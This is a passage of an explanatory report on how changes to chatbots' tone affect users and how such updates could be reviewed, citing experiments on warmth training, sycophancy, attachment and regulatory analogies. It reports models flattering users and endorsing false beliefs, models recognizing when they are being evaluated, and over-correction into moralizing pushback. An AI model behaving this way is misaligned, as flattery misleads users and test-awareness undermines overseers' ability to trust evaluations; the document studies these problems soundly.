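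The shift may also be a benefit, and anyone who multiplies small harms by a billion has to do the same with small benefits. If an update makes everyone 0.03 SD less dependent, about 127,000 fewer people per billion are above the line. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80% in the sensitive conversations it studied.

The multiplication is reasonable under these conditions:

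- The effect comes from a randomized comparison, preferably a repeated one, and the final number keeps its margin of error.
- Researchers measured the harm itself, or have evidence of how the trait they measured leads to harm near the line.
- The people they multiply by resemble the people they tested, or they assume a smaller effect for everyone else.
- They know roughly how long the effect lasts, and add effects together only if there is evidence that they accumulate.
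- They count benefits, and effects on people other than the user, as carefully as harms.

Facebook's estimate of direct votes meets most of these conditions, but the example's figure of 139,000 people meets none, because the 3 SD cutoff and the warmer chatbot's effect are both invented.

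## Does a chatbot's tone change what people believe and do?

The warmer chatbot in that example was imaginary, but researchers have trained or instructed real models to be warmer or more flattering and paid people to talk to them. Their experiments test whether a new tone changes the model's answers, for instance by making it less willing to correct a mistake. They also test whether the tone changes readers, either through the altered answers or because people respond differently to a friendly reply than to a plain one with the same content.

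### What warmth training does to the answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained five models, from the small, open Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

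The researchers put the same questions to the original and warm versions of each model, on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions made more mistakes on all four. Their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions and 4.9 points higher on trivia. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the researchers asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm one invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and wrote that declassified US documents supported the idea.

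The gap also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the averages reach that range only for messages with sadness or a false belief. The upper end presumably describes the worst-affected models. For ordinary factual questions, the 7.4-point average is the better estimate. That is still a large increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm versions were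 also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

Retraining can damage a model in many ways, so the researchers checked whether warmth caused the errors. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm versions scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers then trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Retraining alone therefore doesn't explain the errors, and a company that ran only the standard tests would have missed them.

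A system prompt that asked for warmth had weaker and less consistent effects. But it lowered one model's accuracy by up to 14 points when users stated a false belief, so even a short instruction about tone can affect more than style.

This result may come partly from the researchers counting validating language as a sign of warmth, since a model that learns to validate people will probably validate some of their mistakes. All five models also date from 2024, and companies can train for accuracy and warmth together. The paper suggests using examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. So the study shows that a warm chatbot is likely to be less accurate if the developer does nothing to prevent it, but not that it must be.

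### Flattering advice about a quarrel

When a chatbot agrees with people too readily, it can change how they see their own behavior. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, the first group rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" than the second and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

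The effects were larger in two experiments in which about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single reply. Flattery made them feel 1.5 to 2 points more in the right. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 50% of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

The scenarios came from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts in the live chats, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right to. The experiments also lacked a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people more willing to apologize, rather than flattery making them less willing.

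A behavioral update would rarely turn a disapproving chatbot into a flattering one in every conversation. The update discussed earlier makes a chatbot take the user's side in 55 of 100 quarrels instead of 50. That starting rate is realistic, because Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong by general agreement, and on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. If each additional flattering reply lowers willingness to make amends by 0.49 points, the update lowers the average by about 0.025 points, or roughly 0.013 SD, judging by the spread of answers in the live chats.

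A company would need about 95,000 users per group to detect such a change reliably. That is far more than any of these experiments had, but less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The difficulty for OpenAI would be measuring the right thing, since it would have to ask people about their quarrels rather than about the chatbot.

### The same content in a friendlier voice

One of the scenario experiments also varied the style of the reply. Some people read a warm, human-sounding version and others read a neutral, machine-like one that gave the same verdict on their behavior. The style had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

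*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that friendliness could make a chatbot less persuasive. In the study, 407 people had to decide on a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. They first read the experts' recommendation and then talked to an AI assistant that argued against it. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but for some people it added greetings, praise and emojis. Unless the assistant also tailored its explanations to the person's job or hobbies, these additions made it less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. In every version, more than half of the people who had approved the experts' budget changed their minds, so most of the persuasion seems to have come from the arguments.

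The same team got a different result with factual questions. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, but gave the same answers as the neutral one. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one, even though they could search the web. Perhaps tone matters more when people are unsure of a fact than when they are weighing arguments, but that is a guess, and the two experiments differed in other ways.

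Warmth can be useful too. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a six-week trial of chatbots that coached people to exercise, participants tended to walk more and trust the chatbot more when it was empathetic. But 18 dropped out before the end, so the evidence is weak.

The evidence that a chatbot's tone changes its answers is stronger than the evidence that tone affects users when the answers stay the same. So if a warmer tone leads to worse decisions, it most likely does so by changing what the model says. None of these experiments tested this whole sequence by training a model to be warmer and then checking whether its users came away with more false beliefs.

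### Weeks of conversation with the same chatbot

A single conversation can't show whether people get used to a tone or become attached to it, but four randomized trials followed people for longer. OpenAI and MIT ran one of the earliest, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University ran the largest, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The other two are Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) and a study of flattery, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026).

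| Trial | People | Length | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT | 981 | 4 weeks | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; type of topic |
| UK AI Security Institute and Oxford | 2,028 | 4 weeks | How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship; type of topic; memory |
| Google DeepMind | 992 | 5 days | No personal information, memory of earlier conversations, or answers to a survey |
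| Flattery study | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot |

Kirk and colleagues controlled their chatbot's manner with a *steering vector*, a fixed adjustment to the numbers inside a model as it writes. They applied it at five strengths to make versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking friendship. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired a little of the friendly versions and grown to like the cold ones.

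Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People who used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. They were also about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Both effects were strongest for a moderately friendly version, because the most intense one put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from their unmodified model to that moderate version.

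In the same trial, people who used the relationship-seeking versions for a month moved 14 points toward seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, though on average people still leaned toward "tool". They also became about 5 points more inclined to think that AI is actually conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later.

None of this made people measurably happier or unhappier. The difference in emotional health between the friendly and cold versions was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05. In the flattery study, too, emotional well-being didn't depend on which chatbot people used.

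In the flattery study, only one of the four main outcomes detectably changed. After three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The remaining gap was 0.19 SD smaller than among people with a neutral chatbot. Flattery had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, on how people rated themselves against the average person, or on how well they felt other people understood them. People with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one, reporting 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 SD), but they spent no less time with others, and the researchers had planned the satisfaction comparison only as exploratory.

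Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the average effect in everyday use is probably smaller. They found no sign that the effects were larger among people with weak social ties or more trust in AI advice. This fits Rose's idea of many people each at small risk, although a trial of this size could easily miss moderate differences between groups.

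### Exposure, personalization and heavy use

In the DeepMind trial, participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. They felt closer to it each day and rated it as more competent and more useful. These changes happened at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the participant, so Akbulut and colleagues concluded that repeated exposure mattered more than personalization. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the changes may have come from something other than exposure, such as answering the same survey five times.

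Personalization had some effects. After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less willing to follow its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD, though the gap later narrowed for those whose chatbot used their survey answers. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 SD, so it could have missed many smaller ones. Kirk and colleagues ran a larger, longer trial and also found that memory of past conversations mostly had no effect. These two trials are the closest evidence on whether a chatbot's use of people's names matters, but neither tested names separately.

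The OpenAI and MIT trial is harder to interpret. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT when using the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a four-point scale, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. But a livelier voice may affect people partly by keeping them talking, and adjusting for time removes that part of the effect.

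People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the study. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, though, and becoming lonelier may lead people to talk to a chatbot more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, twice, about a year apart. It found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, but the direction of cause is again unclear, and only 37% of participants answered the second survey.

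Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependency. About 23% of participants fit this pattern. The relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one additional case for every 23 people, compared with the cold ones. This result doesn't justify predicting over 40 million additional cases among a billion users, because the trial's versions were deliberately cold or relationship-seeking, a much bigger difference than most updates make, and the researchers classified people by a month of fluctuating ratings, not by a diagnosis.

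### Ratings that favor the worse version

Participants in these experiments often preferred the version that served them worse. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some called it "objective" or "fair", though it only endorsed what they had done. If a company had run the live chats as an A/B test and measured quality, trust and intention to return, the flattering chatbot would have scored higher on all three. The researchers found the harm only because they also asked about the other person in the quarrel.

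In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. It's reasonable to want to feel understood, but a company that released the most popular of the three would have given everyone the flattering one.

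The timing of ratings makes the problem worse. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the friendly versions' advantage was nearly three times as large in the first conversation as in the twentieth, yet ratings of single conversations are common in both training and testing. Such ratings can reveal that a chatbot is broken or useless, but they are a poor test of tone because warmth and flattery raise the score directly, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update in April 2025. An update could also lose an A/B test because it made the chatbot more honest.

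### Chatbot wording in other people's writing

A chatbot's habits can also reach people who never use it, through text that others write with its help. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this. Kobak and colleagues tracked unusual increases in word frequency across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that had become more common in scientific abstracts and that a model used more than human authors did. They suspect that training on people's preferences is partly responsible, but their small study of readers didn't settle this.

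The effects may go beyond single words. Sourati and colleagues found that when language models rewrote human texts, the rewrites varied 21% to 50% less in complexity than the originals. But in papers on arXiv, where scientists post their research, this variety had begun to decline before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can't be the only cause. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models shifted authors' intended meaning even when asked only to correct grammar.

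Word counts can't show whether an author pasted in a chatbot's text, used a chatbot for light editing, or picked up the words by reading them elsewhere. They also don't measure speech. The counts therefore show that chatbot wording has spread into published writing, but not how far it has changed the way people write or talk on their own.

### Which lessons from feeds carry over

Unlike a feed, a chatbot writes the content itself. A new reward signal can change every sentence of its reply to a person's own problem, so chatbots could plausibly have stronger effects than feeds. The experiments on flattery found effects of around 0.2 SD or more, while many of the effects in the feed experiments were a few hundredths of an SD. But the flattery experiments compared sharply different chatbots and measured responses to things close to the conversation, such as the quarrel people had just discussed.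 A month with a friendlier chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional health, a broader outcome, and several of the feed experiments similarly found no detectable effect on broad political attitudes. It is too early to conclude that chatbots influence people more than feeds do.

Chatbot conversations are also private, so no friends are there to challenge a bad plan that a chatbot endorses, as they could if the user posted it on Facebook. Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to see what an update did. It does make A/B tests easier to interpret, because one user's replies don't normally depend on which version other users have, although an angry message that a user sends can still affect someone outside the test.

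A test on 1% of users should reveal more of an update's full effect for a chatbot's tone than for a feed, because publishers adapt to changes in a feed but not to a chatbot's tone. However, a chatbot's tone can change what users like, and a company that trains its next model on their ratings will pass those preferences on. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot increased people's interest in having an AI companion, so the ratings a company collects after an update may partly reflect the update's effect on users' preferences.

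Neither trial of chatbot memory tested whether it would prolong an update's effects after a rollback. To find out, researchers would have to give people a flattering chatbot for some weeks, switch them to a neutral one and keep measuring the effects.

| Lesson from feeds | Does it apply to chatbots? |
|---|---|
| People may engage more with a version that is worse for them | Yes. Experiments on flattery found higher ratings along with worse judgment |
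| Short tests can mislead | Yes. The appeal of a friendly chatbot shrank over a month while attachment grew |
| A small test misses how publishers will adapt | Mostly not, though the company's own training can adapt |
| Changes for some users affect others too | Partly, through actions that people take on advice and text that they share |
| Switching a change off may not undo its effects | Untested |

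All of this evidence comes from people who agreed to take part in a study, usually for pay and with topics or schedules that researchers had set. None of the studies measured a real change to a chatbot's default behavior for all its users, and apparently no other public study has. The main obstacle is that only the company knows which version each person had and what happened afterward. Outsiders could compare users during a slow release if they knew who had received the change, but the April 2025 update was released over two days, which left almost no time for such a comparison.

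## Which changes need review, and who should be able to stop one?

When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the system prompt on a Sunday night. If every edit had needed a two-week review, users would have waited two more weeks for that change. But a company that reviews only its "major" changes can miss updates like the one that caused the sycophancy, which OpenAI had expected to be subtle. Companies need a quick and easy way to sort changes for review before anyone knows what the changes will do.

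### Sorting by capability

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, examined 143 changelogs (public notes in which developers list their changes) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. According to its summary, *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, meaning harm that spreads widely because many people and products depend on the same model. These updates added features, improved capabilities or made the model available in more places. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

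The 61.1% is the share of updates that could do harm if something went wrong, not the share that did, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Neither percentage matches a whole number out of 143, so the denominator must be different, perhaps because some changelogs list several updates. A more serious limitation is that changelogs contain only what companies chose to announce, so the data would not have included, for example, OpenAI's instruction to use people's names less.

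The Future Society proposes three tiers:

- Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms would require a comprehensive risk assessment.
- Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would get a simpler assessment or none.
- Regulators and companies would encourage updates that improve safety.

Its examples for the top tier include Google's launch of a Gemini app for iPhones. The summary also uses the GPT-4o update as a warning, but that update would probably have fallen outside the top tier because it wasn't meant to add a capability and looked like a minor improvement on paper. The tier for safety updates has a similar gap, since an update that makes a chatbot more careful in a crisis could also make it colder to everyone else. The Future Society recommends monitoring how updates affect behavior over time, which might catch such changes,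 but only after release.

### How nuclear plants, medical devices and cars handle changes

US nuclear plants change constantly, and a rule called 10 CFR 50.59 lets an operator make a change without asking the regulator unless the change requires new technical specifications in the license or meets one of eight criteria. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the rule's text on the government's eCFR site, lists the criteria. Four concern a "more than minimal" increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction. Others cover new types of accident and changes to the methods for calculating whether the plant is safe. An operator that decides it doesn't need permission must write down why and send the regulator a summary of such changes at least every two years.

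AI companies could adopt this requirement to give a written reason for skipping review. Under it, OpenAI would have had to explain in April 2025 why a new reward signal based on clicks couldn't cause a problem that its tests didn't cover. But a nuclear plant can measure a "minimal increase" against a safety analysis that lists possible accidents, and nobody has a comparable list for a chatbot's tone. The rule also seems weak against drift. It compares each change with the latest version of the analysis, which includes changes the operator approved itself, so each in a series of minimal increases could pass.

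Operators can also misjudge their own changes. Starting in 2009, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre plant under this rule, without prior approval. One generator leaked in 2012, and inspectors found premature wear in both reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attributed the wear to vibration caused by design changes, and the company decided in 2013 to close the plant.

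The NRC's inspector general examined the case in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). A former NRC official told investigators that the company should have asked for permission and that the NRC would not have approved the design, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. That was one person's judgment in hindsight, but the inspector general also found that NRC staff had documented reviews of only two of the plant's six updates to its safety analysis in ten years. Staff also often read the two-yearly reports on plants' changes late, sometimes by a year or more. The NRC now wants to give operators more freedom. In July 2026, it proposed letting them use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

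The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. But developers expect to keep changing devices that use AI. To accommodate this, the FDA now lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

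For chatbots, the most useful part of this approach is that the manufacturer has to set its pass marks in advance. The FDA includes "pre-defined acceptance criteria" among the contents of a plan. OpenAI would have found it harder to launch the GPT-4o update if it had set a pass mark for sycophancy before it saw the good A/B results. *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles the FDA published with its Canadian and British counterparts, also calls for ways to stop or reverse a change that misses its pass mark.

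But a device that detects tumors does one task with a measurable error rate, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. A plan can only cover changes that somebody foresaw, and nobody at OpenAI foresaw the goblins. Even most makers of AI devices don't use these plans, according to research by Dabek and colleagues covered in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

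Car software is a closer parallel to system prompts and defaults. Under UN Regulation 156 (2021), a change to configuration settings counts as an update even if the program itself stays the same. Manufacturers must record each update's purpose, what it may affect and whether it passed its tests. They must also consider whether existing test results still apply to the modified vehicle. If xAI had considered the same question for Grok in July 2025, it might have retested the chatbot after changing the software that supplied its instructions.

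Under this regulation, authorities also check the manufacturer's process for handling updates. *Software updates*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes an audit followed by a certificate that lasts up to three years and that RDW can withdraw early. But a regulator would find it much harder to define how agreeable a chatbot should be than how a car's brakes must perform. Restoring old software also returns the brakes to their earlier state, but restoring an earlier version of a chatbot may not undo the habits users formed during a bad update.

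### What the companies' own standards cover

Reviewers could judge a change against standards that AI companies have written, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI says that any employee can propose edits to the Spec and that people from many departments approve the final text. Some of its commitments apply to behavioral updates. OpenAI promises never to use ChatGPT's system prompt to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, and not to optimize replies for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Under the Spec, the model should also be warm and polite without telling white lies that could amount to sycophancy.

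These rules would have given a reviewer clear grounds to object to the GPT-4o update. They are less helpful for deciding how often a model should use someone's name, because tone is an adjustable default and the Spec no longer contains most of its detailed style guidance.

Approving the Spec is also different from approving an update. In its account, OpenAI explains who signs off on the text but not who decides whether a new version of ChatGPT follows it closely enough to release. OpenAI treats trained behavior that contradicts the Spec as a serious bug, but it may fix the bug by changing either the behavior or the Spec. Changing the Spec makes sense if it was wrong, but it also means the standard can be revised to match what the model already does. A reviewer should therefore judge an update against the version of the Spec in force when work on the update began.

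OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests designed to cover as much of the Spec as possible with a few examples. Such tests can show that a model breaks a rule outright, but they are probably too small to detect that it has become slightly more agreeable.

Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. A description of character is harder to turn into pass/fail criteria than a specific rule, but it can cover situations nobody wrote a rule for. OpenAI's promise to let behavior problems block launches goes further than the promises Anthropic and xAI made after their failures, but its effect depends on who decides what counts as a problem.

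### A possible review procedure

The following procedure combines ideas from these industries with lessons from the failures at OpenAI, xAI and Facebook. It is untested as a whole, and its numerical limits are only illustrations.

Before testing starts, the team writes a few sentences about what it is changing, what effect it wants, what might get worse and what result would make it stop. A reviewer could check a plan like "Reduce the share of replies containing the user's name from 90% to about 20%, and stop if it falls below 5%", but "Use names less often" would be too vague.

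The team then answers five screening questions:

- Will the change reach more than 1% of users without their choosing it?
- Could it affect replies to people who are under 18, in crisis, delusional or very attached to the chatbot?
- Could its effects outlast a rollback, for example through saved memories, training data for the next model or decisions that users make?
- Does it change the tone of answers about health or politics?
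- Does it change a reward signal or a test that the company uses to judge the model?

A change that reaches more than 1% of users gets a full review if the answer to any other question is "yes" or "we don't know". A change aimed at teenagers or people in crisis gets a full review no matter how few users it reaches. For any other change, the team records why it skipped the review and goes ahead with the change.

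The team can base some of its answers on evidence by giving the old and new versions the same prompts. The team would need about 1,600 replies from each version to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of quarrels where a chatbot takes the user's side. Software could produce and score those replies in less than a day.

In a full review, reviewers test exactly what users will get, with all the training changes and the system prompt together. The reviewers should include people who understand the possible harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* recommends consulting experts in fields such as psychology while developing chatbots and AI companions.

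The reviewers also compare the update with a fixed older version, because small steps can add up. Suppose a chatbot sides with users in 50% of quarrels, and the company allows each update to raise this by at most two percentage points. Five updates could bring it to 60% without breaking the rule. If the company also limits the total rise to three points a year, a second two-point update in the same year would fail, because it would bring the rate to 54%.

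One named person can then block the release, which makes it clear who has to respond to a warning like the one from OpenAI's testers. That person should work outside the product team, because the team has an interest in launching, and their pay shouldn't depend on engagement. Testers' impressions alone could justify a one-week hold, during which the reviewer has to find a test that could settle the matter. The chief executive could overrule a block, but only by giving reasons in writing.

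Emergencies need a faster route. The company could at any time restore a version that has already passed review. It could release a new fix as soon as a second person agreed, but the fix would expire after 72 hours unless the company had submitted it for ordinary review. The reviewer would later check every use of this route, including whether there was really an emergency.

### Two updates under this procedure

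| Question | Fewer names in ChatGPT, September 2026 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of users? | Yes | Yes |
| Replies to vulnerable users? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Effects that outlast a rollback? | Probably not | Possibly, through users' decisions |
| Tone on health or politics? | Only in the use of names | Unknown |
| Reward signal or test? | Not if it was only a line in the system prompt | Yes, a new signal based on clicks |
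| Outcome | Full review, probably short | Full review |

The change to names is minor, but it gets a full review because nobody knows whether people confide more in a chatbot that uses their name. A reviewer could probably approve it the same day, because users were complaining about too much familiarity and the edit reduced it. An edit that made ChatGPT use names more often would deserve closer review.

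Reviewing GPT-6.2 would have mattered more for names than reviewing the September edit. OpenAI would have had to ask whether its earlier results still held for the new model. Counting names in a few hundred replies would probably have shown that they had almost disappeared, whether the cause was the old instruction or something in the new model's training.

The GPT-4o update would have needed a full review because it added a reward signal and went to everyone, even if nobody suspected that it would make the model flatter users. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, so the reviewer could have demanded a test for it. The testers' doubts could have justified a week's delay. If the update had still been released, the emergency route would have allowed the Sunday-night edit to the system prompt.

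It's easy, though, to design a procedure that catches a failure everyone already knows about. A reviewer who saw good A/B results might still have approved the update, as OpenAI did. The procedure would also have required a review of the reward signal for the Nerdy personality, but no reviewer would have thought to count how often the model mentioned goblins.

### Cost, delay and box-ticking

The cost depends mainly on how many changes need a full review. Suppose a company makes 500 changes a year, a full review takes 40 hours of work, and a screening takes half an hour. (These numbers are invented.) Reviewing everything would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 full-time employees. If screening sends 10% of changes to full review, the total falls to 2,250 hours, or slightly more than one employee. If teams answer "we don't know" so often that half the changes need a full review, the total is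 10,250 hours, or about six employees. Even that is a small expense for a company with a billion users, though it could be a serious expense for a startup.

A stronger objection is that review delays updates, and some updates prevent harm. Delaying OpenAI's October 2025 update on sensitive conversations by a week, for example, would have left people in distress with the worse replies for longer. The emergency route could cover such an update, but teams would then have a reason to describe ordinary updates as safety fixes. Checking every use of the route afterward would discourage this but not prevent it. For most changes of tone, waiting a few days would do users very little harm.

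Box-ticking is the hardest problem. Southern California Edison followed a formal procedure for deciding whether it needed permission, and the plant still closed. Teams could learn which answers avoid a full review. Even conscientious teams may struggle. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that organizations find it difficult to anticipate the risks of AI systems and to tell whether they have reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

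A partial remedy is to give full reviews to a random sample of the changes that skipped them. In the example where 10% of changes need a full review, 450 skip it. Reviewing 23 of those would take another 920 hours. If teams had wrongly exempted 20 changes, the sample would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one. Reviewers could also talk to the people who filled in the forms. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes interviews as part of the agency's audits under Regulation 156.

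The company should also count how often the reviewer blocks a release. If the reviewer approves hundreds of changes and never blocks one, the teams may be doing excellent work, or the reviewer may have no real power. To tell which, someone would have to read the reviews and the reasons for overruling any of them.

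## How should a change be tested and released in stages?

A reviewer who can block an update still needs evidence about what the update does. Automated tests can show within hours that a chatbot has become more flattering, but a user may take months to become dependent on it. A company therefore needs several kinds of test, and it should keep most people on the old version until the slower tests have produced results.

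### Automated tests

Before an update reaches anyone, the company can have another model score the old and new versions' replies to the same prompts. This is the cheapest way to detect a small change in a known behavior.

In October 2025 OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. It checks whether replies break the company's rules on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, the company also has a model play a difficult user in long conversations, because some problems appear only after many exchanges.

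Two tests of the same behavior can give different results. In late 2025 Anthropic had one model act out worrying scenarios with the model under test, while another model graded the conversation. Three new Claude models each scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than an older one. Anthropic then had the new models continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude may have flattered the user. Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in 10%. The company thinks this gap reflects a trade-off, since it had trained Haiku to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive. Tests should therefore check for excessive pushback as well as sycophancy. When Anthropic made Sonnet 5 less sycophantic, discouraging and moralizing replies became slightly more common.

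The wording of a test also affects its result. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models play a game in which each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. They pre-filled the answer 26, which no sensible strategy leads to. When the prompt read "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want", GPT-5.4 had a 27% chance of answering 26. When it read that the value "has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another", the chance was 88%.

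Taking tokens from a pool is very different from advising someone about a quarrel, and the models had to answer without reasoning first, so swings this large may be unusual. But a company that tests sycophancy with one fixed prompt can't tell how much of the score comes from the phrasing. It could write each question in 20 ways and report the spread of scores along with the average.

Companies also need to test the product that people will use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through the API, the connection that software developers use. A model played users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination, and its human graders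 agreed only moderately. Still, most outside tests use the API and could miss such differences. The long conversations also showed that, in the app, GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, whereas GPT-5 suggested it more as the conversation went on.

Automated tests mostly miss problems that nobody thought to look for. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

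### Experts, then volunteers

Expert testers can notice a problem that has no test, as OpenAI's did before the GPT-4o update. They need only a few days, but they can cover only a small number of conversations. If 15 testers have 20 conversations each, they have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that occurs in one conversation in 100. For a fault that occurs in one in 10,000, the chance is 3%. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well. They are probably good judges of tone, but they may not react to it as a lonely or anxious user would.

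Volunteers can use the new version for their own purposes for a week or more and describe what bothers them. They have also agreed to try something unproven, which is a good reason to give it to them first. But people who sign up for early versions are likely to be enthusiasts, so their approval is weak evidence of how other people will react. Without a comparison group, the company also can't tell whether the update caused what they report.

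### What should an A/B test measure?

A small A/B test shows how the update affects ordinary users compared with the old version. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, cites a survey which found that most such tests in the industry last two weeks or less. That is long enough to find bugs, annoyances and immediate changes in use. But short tests overrepresent heavy users, because someone who opens the app once a month may not appear in the data.

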